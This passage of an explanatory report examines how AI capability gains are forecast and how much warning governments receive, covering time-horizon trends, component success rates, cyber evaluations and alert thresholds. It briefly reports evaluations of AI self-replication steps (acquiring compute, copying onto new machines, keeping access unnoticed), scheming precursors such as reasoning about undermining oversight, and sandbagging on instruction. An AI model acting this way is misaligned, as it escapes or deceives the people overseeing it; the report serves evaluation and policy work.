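The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On average, tasks that take a person 20 minutes were therefore only slightly harder for an AI than tasks that take 3 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one required a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An AI with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon had similar success rates on tasks of every length.

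Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curve by fitting it to four-fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest. It predicted better than the straight-line version on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. The two methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest AIs, so the new curve changes the earlier part of the trend more than the latest points.

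It also raises doubt about what the trend measures. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the ability α on a suitable scale, it matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's graph may therefore be a good record of ability with misleading units. A forecaster could extend the trend in ability with some confidence and still not know how many hours of work a future level of ability corresponds to.

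The conversion is unknown for tasks longer than about 30 hours, where METR's older data end. If *f* is flat from one day to one month, a modest improvement in ability would take the horizon from a day to a month. If it is steep there, the horizon could stall while ability keeps rising at its usual rate. Fitting a better curve to shorter tasks can't show which is true. Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty in other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite weak relationships between the two in METR's own study of video understanding and in a later study of a broad range of jobs.

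### Multiplying component forecasts

A forecaster first lists the components a task requires and how often it requires each one. They then measure each component's success rate under realistic conditions and extend its trend to the date in question. Multiplying the predicted success rates gives a forecast for the whole task, which may need adjusting for error repair and for components that tend to fail together.

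Small mistakes in this procedure add up. Suppose the forecaster predicts a 90% success rate for each of a task's ten components and 35% for the whole task. The table shows what could happen instead.

| What the forecaster got wrong | Actual end-to-end success |
|---|---|
| Every component is really at 0.87 | 25% |
| Every component is really at 0.93 | 48% |
| Each component is off by about 0.03, in unrelated directions | typically 31% to 39% |
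| The task has an eleventh component, at 0.50 | 17% |
| The task has an eleventh component, at 0.05 | 2% |
| All ten rates are right, but failures are not independent | anywhere from 0% to 90% |

Errors in the component estimates partly cancel if they are unrelated, but not if they are shared. Shared errors are also more likely, because forecasters often measure all of an agent's components in the same way. If every test starts from a clean, prepared situation, as the isolated tests of robot skills did, every estimate will be too high.

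An error in the predicted success rate may still mean only a small error in the predicted date. If each component's error rate halves every year, a component at 0.87 reaches 0.90 about four and a half months later, and one at 0.93 passed 0.90 about six months earlier. The forecast of 35% would be wrong by 10 to 13 points, but the predicted date would be off by about half a year at most. An omitted component is a bigger risk to the forecast because nobody knows whether it is improving. If its success rate stays at 0.05, end-to-end success can't exceed 5%, however good the other ten become.

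Forecasters also lack the data to do this well. To learn how components combine, they need results for the same AI systems on each component and on the whole task. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast milestones in AI capability and became an audit of the evidence. It describes records that rarely cover both a system's capabilities and the resources behind it. Benchmarks sometimes changed scale between versions, and test procedures changed too. Many results came from a few sources, so several trends may share one evaluator's mistakes.

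### Progress before the first success

Neither procedure works well when the score on the whole task has always been zero. Evaluators can look for progress in several other ways.

The simplest way to measure a low success rate is to make many more attempts. If an agent fails *n* attempts in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That limit is 3% after a hundred failures and 0.3% after a thousand. The approximation is less accurate for small *n*; after ten failures it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. With enough attempts, it is possible to detect success rates much too low for a user to notice, and to see whether they are rising.

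It is harder to predict from a rare success when an agent will succeed half the time. Suppose an agent finishes a task once in a thousand attempts, and time horizons double every four months. The half-life model predicts that the agent will succeed half the time once its horizon is about ten times as long, which takes 13 months. METR's logistic curve with β = 0.86 requires almost 12 doublings, or nearly four years. The half-life model may suit a single task better, since METR's curve averages over tasks of different difficulty, but a few rare successes aren't enough to determine which model is right.

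Partial credit gives more information from the same number of runs. Suppose a task has five stages and the agent passes each one 40% of the time, so it completes about 1% of attempts. In 250 complete runs, an evaluator would see two or three successes, and the estimated success rate would typically be off by about 60% of the true rate. If the evaluator instead made 50 runs from the start of each stage and multiplied the five pass rates, the typical error would fall to about 40%. Those runs are also shorter and cheaper, but the product will be too high if the starting points are cleaner than the ones the agent would reach on its own.

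Some tasks allow a finer score than a count of stages. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person are equally good value, based on how much each has to spend to achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its first test, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and people needed roughly $2,500 of work for each further 1%. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The six models' horizons were between zero and $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed to make progress at first, but their gains turned out to be random noise, so evaluators who give credit for tiny improvements have to check them carefully.

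Another method is an oracle experiment, in which the evaluator gives the agent the correct result of the hardest step. If an agent fails all 50 attempts at a task but finishes 20 of 50 with that help, end-to-end success should approach 40% once the agent masters the step. The experiment predicts how much success will rise, but not when. It also tests components that the agent never reached by itself. In AISI's Cooling Tower exercise, an evaluator could have learned more about Claude Mythos Preview's industrial skills by letting it past the point where it got stuck.

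Evaluators can also fine-tune a model on the task, which means training it briefly on worked examples. If a few examples raise success from zero to a substantial rate, the model probably already had the components and lacked only the answer format or a way to combine them. Similarly, Krishnamurthy's team found that their small model could learn longer chains of arithmetic after seeing examples with two parts. But training can also teach a missing ability. The number of examples needed helps distinguish these cases, since a model that needs only a few is closer to success than one that needs thousands.

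According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published the perplexity of its models over time in November 2026 and proposed using this much more general signal to track the pace of AI development. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so it falls as the training loss falls. It can improve steadily while the score on a difficult task stays at zero. Forecasting success on that task requires knowing the perplexity at which models begin to succeed, and Du and colleagues' work on loss thresholds shows that this level differs from test to test.

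### Inferring skill from other tests

Forecasters can also estimate a model's general skill from tests on which it does score above zero, then use that skill to predict a harder test. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared this two-step method with fitting a curve directly to benchmark scores. The direct method is:

score = σ(*a* × date + *b*)

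The two-step method first predicts skill from the release date, then predicts the score from skill:

skill = *c* × date + *d*

score = σ(*e* × skill + *g*)

The researchers tried two measures of skill. One was a combined score, the single number that best summarizes a model's results on several benchmarks. The other was the model's Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The researchers also tried training compute in place of the release date.

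Pimpale's team tested each method by fitting it to older models and predicting how newer ones would do on six benchmarks. The data covered 38 models. The table gives the typical error for the leading models, in percentage points.

| Starting point | Direct method | Through Elo | Through the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

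Adding the combined score reduced the error whether the forecast started from release dates or from compute. Adding Elo improved the forecast from release dates but made the one from compute much worse. Small differences in the table mean little, because there were few leading models to test against and some of the test periods covered only two months.

The two-step method can use progress that doesn't yet appear in scores on the harder test. But some models must already score above zero on that test, or the position of the second curve can't be determined. The method also reduces all of a model's abilities to one number, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, so it can't detect when a task depends on one weak component.

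### How the forecasts turned out

Pimpale and colleagues used the method with release dates and Elo ratings to forecast agent performance in January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair bugs in real software projects, they predicted that an agent in their own simple harness would solve 54% of the tasks and that the best agent in any harness would solve 87%. The gap reflects how much the harness mattered when they wrote, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in their harness and 62.2% in the best public one.

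*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 as a November 2025 milestone on this benchmark. Anthropic reported that it scored 80.9%, about six points below the forecast for the best agents, which is within the backtest's typical error. The researchers had expected their forecast to be too low, because their method ignored the extra computing power that reasoning models use when they answer. They had also assumed that a score of 100% was possible, which makes a forecast too high if some tasks are faulty.

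The 54% prediction is harder to check because it applies only to the team's simple harness, which stopped an agent after 50 messages or two million tokens. A high score from a better harness would not show that the forecast was wrong. Forecasts for harder tests can also be difficult to prove wrong but uninformative. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

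Other forecasts turned out to be much too slow. Researchers used data from 2019 to April 2026 to predict time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning. Their median forecast was that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, only months after the last data in the forecast. The estimate is uncertain because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, but even its lower limit of 8 minutes is above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

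Human forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions. The superforecasters gave about a 2% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave about 9%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, the institute found that superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and experts about 25%.

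Four questions are too few to judge anyone's forecasting skill, especially since one surprise in AI research could affect them all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), finds that the field as a whole has too few resolved forecasts to check how reliable forecasters are. AI systems often reach the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years, so a benchmark may stop being informative before a long-range forecast about it resolves. Long-range forecasts can also change quickly. In the largest survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between editions a year apart.

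A forecast can also fail because the best models are not public. In November 2026, METR published an investigation of AI research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the company's own version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

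The unreleased models showed an acceleration that was not clear from public models alone. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

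### Benchmarks and real research work

These forecasts mostly underestimated progress, but they concern tests with clear answers. Internal OpenAI figures suggest that extending such trends to everyday work can overestimate progress. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the company's 80% time horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's graph would predict, and that the gap is widening.

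OpenAI's published success rates for its agents allow a rough check of this. The first two rows of the next table count research tasks that agents completed without human help, and come from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The other two rows come from drawing a logistic curve through each pair of success rates, with the tasks placed at the geometric midpoint of their range.

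| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Naam's claim about the 80% horizon is therefore compatible with the rapid growth in METR's graph. The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they lie far below the length of the shortest tasks in the data. The success rates are also OpenAI's own estimates.

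The horizons differ even more in length than in growth rate. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's internal work is 2.2 hours, about one-eighteenth of the work week that Faisal's article gives for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. Some of that gap comes from different tasks and different definitions of success. But a company that used METR's horizon to decide how much work to give its agents would badly overestimate what they could finish alone.

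The same data show why a forecast for one kind of work can't be used for a project that needs several. TechRadar reports that from August to October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on an estimated 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. If a project needed one task of each kind and they succeeded independently, agents would complete it about 17% of the time.

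### Where each procedure has done better

Extrapolating from whole-task results has worked best for averages over many similar tasks, where a single missing component has little effect. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was off by about six points after eleven months. METR's original trend correctly predicted continued exponential growth but underestimated its rate. The method has worked less well when the pace of progress changed, as it did with reasoning models, and when forecasters applied it to work unlike the tests.

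Forecasts made from component success rates have no comparable record, because researchers have mostly multiplied the rates after they knew the end-to-end result. Those calculations were too high for Claude Mythos Preview on AISI's network attack (46% predicted, 30% observed) and too low for the investigations of natural disasters (about 7% predicted, 35% observed). Errors of that size would make the method a poor way to forecast an exact score.

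Component analysis has done better at finding what would make a score jump. OpenAI identified lost memory as a bottleneck on ARC-AGI-3 two months before ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra. In those tests, the harness that preserved the model's reasoning added 36 points at maximum effort. A forecaster extrapolating from the standard harness's scores would have had no reason to expect that gain.

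## How much warning policymakers get

A forecast that an ability is about to jump helps a government only if it comes early enough to act on. Warning time is the interval between a usable signal that a capability is coming and its arrival. Officials spend part of that interval checking the signal, agreeing on a response and carrying it out, and what remains is the usable warning:

usable warning = (arrival − signal) − (time to decide + time to act)

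Suppose tests in January show that a capability will probably arrive in September. A government needs three months to agree on a new rule and seven more to put it into force. It has eight months of warning but needs ten, so the rule takes effect in November, two months after the capability is expected.

### Smooth progress and a single fix

Take a task with many equal, independent steps, and suppose the error rate per step halves every *T* months. Let the signal be the moment when the agent finishes 5% of its attempts, and the arrival the moment when it finishes 50%. An agent that averages *m* errors per task succeeds with a probability of about e^(−*m*), so it averages ln(20), or 3.0, errors at the signal and ln(2), or 0.69, at the arrival. The average has to fall by a factor of 4.3, which takes log₂(4.3), or about 2.1, halvings:

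warning time ≈ 2.1 × *T*

In this formula, the warning time doesn't depend on the number of steps. An agent masters a longer task later because the task requires a lower error rate, but its success rate takes just as long to rise from 5% to 50%. The formula slightly overestimates the warning time for short tasks, and the exact figure for five steps is 1.8*T*. If *T* is four months, which is close to recent estimates for time horizons, the warning time is about eight months.

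Evaluators can get an earlier signal by making more attempts.

| Success rate at the signal | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success | Wait until 50% if *T* is 4 months | Wait until 50% if *T* is 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 5% | 59 | 8 months | 17 months |
| 1% | about 300 | 11 months | 22 months |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 13 months | 27 months |

Moving the signal from 5% to 0.1% takes about fifty times as many attempts and gains only five months when *T* is four.

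These figures apply to a single task. The average success rate over tasks of varied difficulty rises more slowly. On METR's logistic curve with β = 0.86, the average takes almost five doublings of the time horizon, or 20 months, to rise from 5% to 50%. A government worried about one kind of attack may therefore have much less time than a benchmark average suggests.

The interval can also shrink to zero. In the earlier four-component task, success rose from 9% to 77% when developers fixed the weak component. If that component had started at 0.01 instead of 0.10, the agent would have finished less than 1% of its attempts, and a single release would have raised its success rate past both 5% and 50%. An evaluator who counted only finished tasks would have had no warning before that release. One who also tested the other three components would have known that only one fix was needed, but not when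 it would come.

### The cyber record

Mollick expects little warning because a laboratory can remove a bottleneck suddenly, while Gusev and Bernal Neira consider progress steady enough to plan for. Cyber capability is a good test of these claims because AISI has measured it repeatedly and OpenAI has published decisions about it with their dates.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presented this figure as an upper bound. In February 2026, AISI put the doubling time at 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

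Under the product formula, task length doubles when the error rate halves. An official who relied on the November estimate of the doubling time would have expected 17 months between 5% and 50% success on a given attack. The February estimate, made three months later, cut that to ten months. Part of the revision probably came from the choice of starting date, since the February estimate covered only the period after reasoning models appeared in late 2024. No single model drove the February estimate, which stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out.

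AISI could not tell whether the two newest models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. Its test suite had no task longer than 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without a limit on the number of tokens, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. Its measurements were therefore least precise at the most worrying level of capability. AISI says its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

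OpenAI's decisions give a second set of dates. Its Preparedness Framework links levels of dangerous capability to safeguards, and its levels for cybersecurity include High and, above it, Critical. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, as a precaution, according to its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after tests "over the past few days", the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

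The step from High to Critical therefore took about seven months, and the public had 27 days between the first specific notice and the release. The High designation gave some warning, but no date for the next level. The seven-month figure is approximate because a company that applies a level as a precaution does not know exactly when a model reached it.

Critical is defined as an end-to-end capability. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI also had some control over when this capability arrived. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company slowed the release after its August finding. A developer can give everyone else more warning by holding a model back, but only until a competitor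 releases a similar one.

Policymakers can also use a leading company's result to anticipate what anyone will soon be able to download. AISI found that an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, trailed the best models on cyber tests by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Users can remove the safeguards from such models with few resources. If the gap holds, open-weight models would match Astra between January and April 2027, five to eight months after the August notice. AISI's trends report calls this kind of delay an "adaptation buffer", which defenders can use to fix weaknesses while the most capable systems still have strong safeguards.

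On this record, Mollick is too pessimistic about foreseeing the direction of progress but roughly right about the specific warning. Anyone who followed AISI's results in 2025 had good reason to expect much stronger cyber capabilities, and no single fix is known to explain the rise. But progress was faster than estimated, and notice that a particular model might be Critical came less than a month before its release. Steady progress also doesn't guarantee enough time. Gusev and Bernal Neira themselves write, "Institutions change over years, while models improve over months." They point out that a safeguard designed around current models comes into force after newer models have replaced them.

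Watching for new releases is not enough either. The first version of Mythos Preview to finish AISI's industrial exercise was a later checkpoint, meaning a state saved from further training of the same model.

### Tests of precursor capabilities

If *T* is four months, even a success rate of one in a thousand gives only about 13 months of warning. Officials who need more time have to watch something that improves earlier than the whole task. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposes watching precursor capabilities, which it calls "but for" skills because a certain action is impossible without them. Pistillo and Stix borrowed the idea from event trees, diagrams nuclear engineers use to describe how an accident could unfold.

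In their example, a thief who wants to empty a vault needs locksmithing, which requires skill with tools, which requires hand-eye coordination. Many innocent activities also require coordination, so it is a much weaker sign of burglary risk than locksmithing is. They also sketch the precursors of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. For example, a system must be able to reason that other people can affect it before it can reason about the need to undermine oversight.

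If a capability requires a precursor skill, its success rate can't exceed the precursor's. Failing a well-run test of the precursor is therefore strong evidence that a model lacks the capability, but passing is much weaker evidence that the model has it. With five required precursors at 60% each, end-to-end success would be about 8% if failures were independent, but it could be anywhere from zero to 60% if they were not.

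AISI tested models on self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on less than 5% of attempts at 11 precursor tasks, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded on more than 60%. The models were strongest at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at the later ones, copying themselves onto a new machine and keeping access to it. In the real world, a model would have to complete all of these stages in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI therefore judged that models were unlikely to self-replicate outside the laboratory, despite the rise in average success on the individual tasks.

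AISI found a similar gap in biology. Models could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, even when the instructions did not name the sequences. They still struggled to produce a complete design, for instance joining the sequences in the wrong order. A warning based only on retrieval would have come before the models could do the whole task. Retrieval results can't show whether assembly will improve soon, which would make the warning useful, or never, which would make it a false alarm.

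Precursor tests can also miss a danger. A model that lacks the tested skill may still complete the task another way. A weak harness can also make a precursor skill look absent. When AISI staff spent two weeks improving the harness for one leading model, the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and the best harness needed only about 13% of the tokens to reach the same performance. Models might also underperform on purpose (sandbagging). AISI had seen models do this when told to, but had not caught one doing it unprompted in its test runs.

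Developers usually see the results first, and outsiders often learn of them late. Pistillo and Stix note that OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but published the system card with its risk scores on August 8, almost three months later. The EU's AI Act gives providers up to two weeks to notify the European Commission that a model has high-impact capabilities. Pistillo and Stix want developers to report a precursor as soon as they detect it, before release, to a government body such as AISI. *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), a summary of this work by their organization, Apollo Research, adds that such institutes should alert each other.

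Faster reporting would have given policymakers little extra warning about Astra, because OpenAI published its August notice the day after reaching its conclusion. To warn them much earlier, the company would have had to run an informative test sooner, perhaps on a precursor or a less finished version of the model.

### Alert thresholds below the level of concern

Most large AI developers have a frontier safety policy like OpenAI's, which defines capability levels in advance and commits the company to stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. To give warning, the company also needs an alert threshold, a lower level that it expects a model to pass well before the dangerous one.

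Under the smooth model, if a response takes *R* months and the dangerous level is 50% success, the alert should sound when success on the whole task reaches 0.5 raised to the power 2^(*R*/*T*).

| Time needed to respond | Alert level if *T* is 4 months | Alert level if *T* is 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 31% | 41% |
| 6 months | 14% | 31% |
| 12 months | 0.4% | 14% |
| 18 months | about 1 in 6 million | 4% |

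A company that expects slow progress and sets its alert at 14% would have a year to respond if it is right, but six months if *T* is four. If the response takes 18 months and progress is fast, the necessary alert level would be too low for any evaluator to detect by counting finished tasks, so the alert would have to be based on precursors or on the accuracy of single steps.

Existing policies are far less exact than this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic's policy of that year 25% on how well it defined its thresholds in numbers. One threshold was whether a model could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company, and two evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model had met it. The evaluation also faulted the policy for not tying its thresholds to the tests the company runs.

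Separate thresholds can also miss dangerous combinations, because they do not usually account for capabilities that compound (*The Loss of Control Playbook*, 2025). Suppose an attack needs two skills, and a company sets an alert at an 80% success rate for each. If success on one skill is independent of success on the other, a model with 85% on one and 20% on the other would complete the attack 17% of the time and set off an alert. A model with 75% on both would complete it 56% of the time without setting off an alert. Basing the alert on the product of the two success rates, or on a test that needs both skills at once, would rank the two models correctly.

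Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, wants standards bodies to agree on a list of precursors for each dangerous capability, which companies would then use as triggers. He considers two objections: experts understand AI capabilities too poorly to write such a list, and an international standard usually takes about three years. If time horizons double every four months, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about 500-fold in that time. He answers that companies could first agree among themselves on the least disputed parts of the list, and standards bodies could refine it later. This would help with the delay but not with precursors that nobody has thought of, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* finds no consensus even on which capabilities a system would need to escape human control.

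Governments can also set their own alert levels. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* describes five severity levels for loss of control, modeled on the "indications and warning" systems familiar to policymakers. The levels are meant to help policymakers decide when to intervene. But outsiders would still rely on the companies' tests. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), developers' thresholds differ substantially, and no one can reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

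### Forecasts under the EU code

An alert threshold responds only once a test result reaches it, whereas a forecast can give a date before any result comes close. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) helps companies comply with the AI Act. Pistillo reports that its second draft called for developers to give best-effort estimates of when risks would arise, expressed for instance as ranges or probability distributions. The final text appears to keep this idea, since a METR (2025) template based mainly on the final safety chapter has a section called "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

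Developers are well placed to make these forecasts because they know what they are training, how much computing power they will use and which weaknesses their researchers are close to fixing. Under the draft, they would make the document available to the EU's AI Office. A developer's forecast is the only instrument discussed here that could give a date when a bottleneck will be removed.

A probability distribution over arrival dates would be more useful to an official than a single date. If a company's median estimate is that a capability will arrive in 12 months, but it sees a 10% chance of arrival within four, a government that needs six months to respond has more than a 10% chance of being late.

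The European Commission describes the code as voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. A "best effort" commitment is hard to enforce, and a company may prefer to forecast a late date if an early one would bring more scrutiny. Honest forecasts can also fail, as AISI's eight-month doubling time did within a few months. If providers stated the doubling time they assumed and the model weaknesses they expected to persist, the AI Office could at least see when a forecast had gone out of date.

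### Risk models that split a harm into steps

A capability level is only a stand-in for the harm that people could do with it. A risk model makes the connection explicit by following an attack from the first attempt to the damage. In its simplest form:

expected harm = attempts × *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ × damage per success

Each *s* is the chance that an attacker gets through one stage after completing the earlier ones. If AI raises that chance from 0.2 to 0.6 at two stages, expected harm becomes nine times as large, however difficult the other stages are. Policymakers can therefore use the model to see which test results matter most and to turn a limit on acceptable harm into a limit on capability.

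*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses this kind of reasoning to derive thresholds that all developers could share and that account for how they release their models. It proposes a minimum threshold for cyber risk but acknowledges that the numbers are very uncertain. It lacks a key input for biological risk, which is experts' estimates of how much AI helps at each stage.

AISI measured how AI affects one stage of recovering a virus, which is writing a feasible laboratory protocol. Non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing one, compared with people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). How much this raises the chance of completing every stage depends on how many people would have written a feasible protocol without AI. If 10% would have, the same odds ratio raises that to 34%, more than three times as many. If half would have, it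 raises that to 82%, 1.6 times as many. Someone would still have to carry out the protocol by hand.

Uncertainty also multiplies across the stages. If each of five estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of 32 if all the errors point the same way, and typically by a factor of almost five if they are independent. The data are also split between organizations. Developers and evaluators know how models perform, while security agencies know more about how many people would attempt an attack and where they usually fail. A model built without the agencies' information may describe a path that no attacker would choose.

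### Profiles of uneven ability

Evaluators can track a model's strengths and weaknesses across many tasks instead of starting from one harm. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, suggest doing this with a "jaggedness profile". Most of the information could come from public benchmarks if people have taken the same tests. The authors work at Google DeepMind but present the proposal as their own opinion.

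The jaggedness index is the standard deviation, across tasks, of a model's score relative to people's. The relative score for each task is the model's score minus the average human score, divided by the standard deviation of the human scores. Relative scores are capped, for example at 3 and −3, so that one extreme skill doesn't dominate. The index is zero for a model that is above or below people by the same number of standard deviations on every task. The worked example uses two benchmarks and compares the models with human experts on mathematics.

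| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The index fell by about 0.6 because visual reasoning, the weaker skill, improved more. Morris and colleagues suggest that large changes in the index could be an early sign of safety problems. They also argue that complex catastrophic actions require several skills at once, so a rising minimum level of ability may show that a model is becoming able to carry out complex plans.

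The profile is more useful for warning than the index. Removing a bottleneck makes the index fall, and a dangerous new strength makes it rise, so an official would have to worry about changes in either direction. The index also gives every task equal weight, although an attack may need only three of them, and improvements beyond the cap don't affect it. The profile avoids the first two problems because it shows which skill is lowest. If a model is strong at everything an attack requires except one skill, that skill is the one to monitor.

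Even the full profile compares models with people and does not measure how often a step succeeds. A model that is slightly better than the average person at a skill may still be far too unreliable for a task that uses the skill fifty times. Morris and colleagues leave testing their measures to future research, so nobody yet knows whether a change in either one precedes a change in risk.

### Detecting a change of pace

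All of these calculations depend on *T*, so an early sign that progress has sped up would be valuable. Epoch AI claims that its capabilities index could provide one, and possibly warn that AI has begun to accelerate its own development. In simulations, the method reliably detected a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months.

The claim comes from synthetic data with one sudden change of pace, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a real acceleration may be more gradual. The one large speedup in the real index took longer to establish. Epoch AI published its careful test of that speedup in April 2026, about 19 months after the first reasoning models, although nobody had been using the method to monitor for speedups in real time.

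Detection within three months may also be too slow. If *T* falls from four months to two, the climb from 5% to 50% takes about four months instead of eight. An official who learned of the change two to three months into that climb would have one to two months left. The index also relies mainly on published results, so it can't show a speedup in models that a company uses only internally, like the one METR found at Anthropic. A warning based on a company's internal scores could come earlier, but only if the company shared them.

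### False alarms

Any test sensitive enough to give a year of warning will sometimes give a false alarm, because the components may never combine or a bottleneck the tests don't measure may persist. How much false alarms matter depends on the cost of preparing. If preparing costs 1 unit and being caught unprepared costs 20, a government should prepare whenever it sees more than a 5% chance that the capability will arrive, even though up to 19 in 20 alarms could be false. If preparing costs 10 units, it should prepare only when the chance is above 50%.

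Sarma and colleagues apply this reasoning to the infrastructure for testing AI systems. Being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability is much worse than building that infrastructure too early, so they advise security policy to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. The argument is strong for inexpensive measures that are useful even if the alarm is false, such as tests, emergency plans and repairs to vulnerable software, but weaker for halting a company's training runs. Safeguards also have drawbacks. According to Axios, OpenAI warned that Astra's protections might mistake legitimate activity for misuse, and could slow or stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

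*The Closing Window* (2026) argues for acting before the evidence is clear, because governments may lose the ability to restrain AI while they wait. Specialized chips are spreading to more countries, and AI companies are racing to automate their own research. The paper also acknowledges that nobody knows how to measure whether a system is capable enough to drive catastrophically dangerous AI development by itself. Its argument is therefore stronger for steps that keep later options open, most of which a government can reverse if the danger doesn't appear, than for restrictions that would be burdensome to maintain for years without a clear signal.

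Governments can also gain usable warning by responding faster. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* argues that states need to decide who will act, and with what authority and resources, well before a model crosses a threshold. In the opening example, the government spent three of its eight months agreeing on a rule. If it had agreed on the rule beforehand, it could have started the seven months of work immediately, and the rule would have taken effect in August, a month before the capability arrived.
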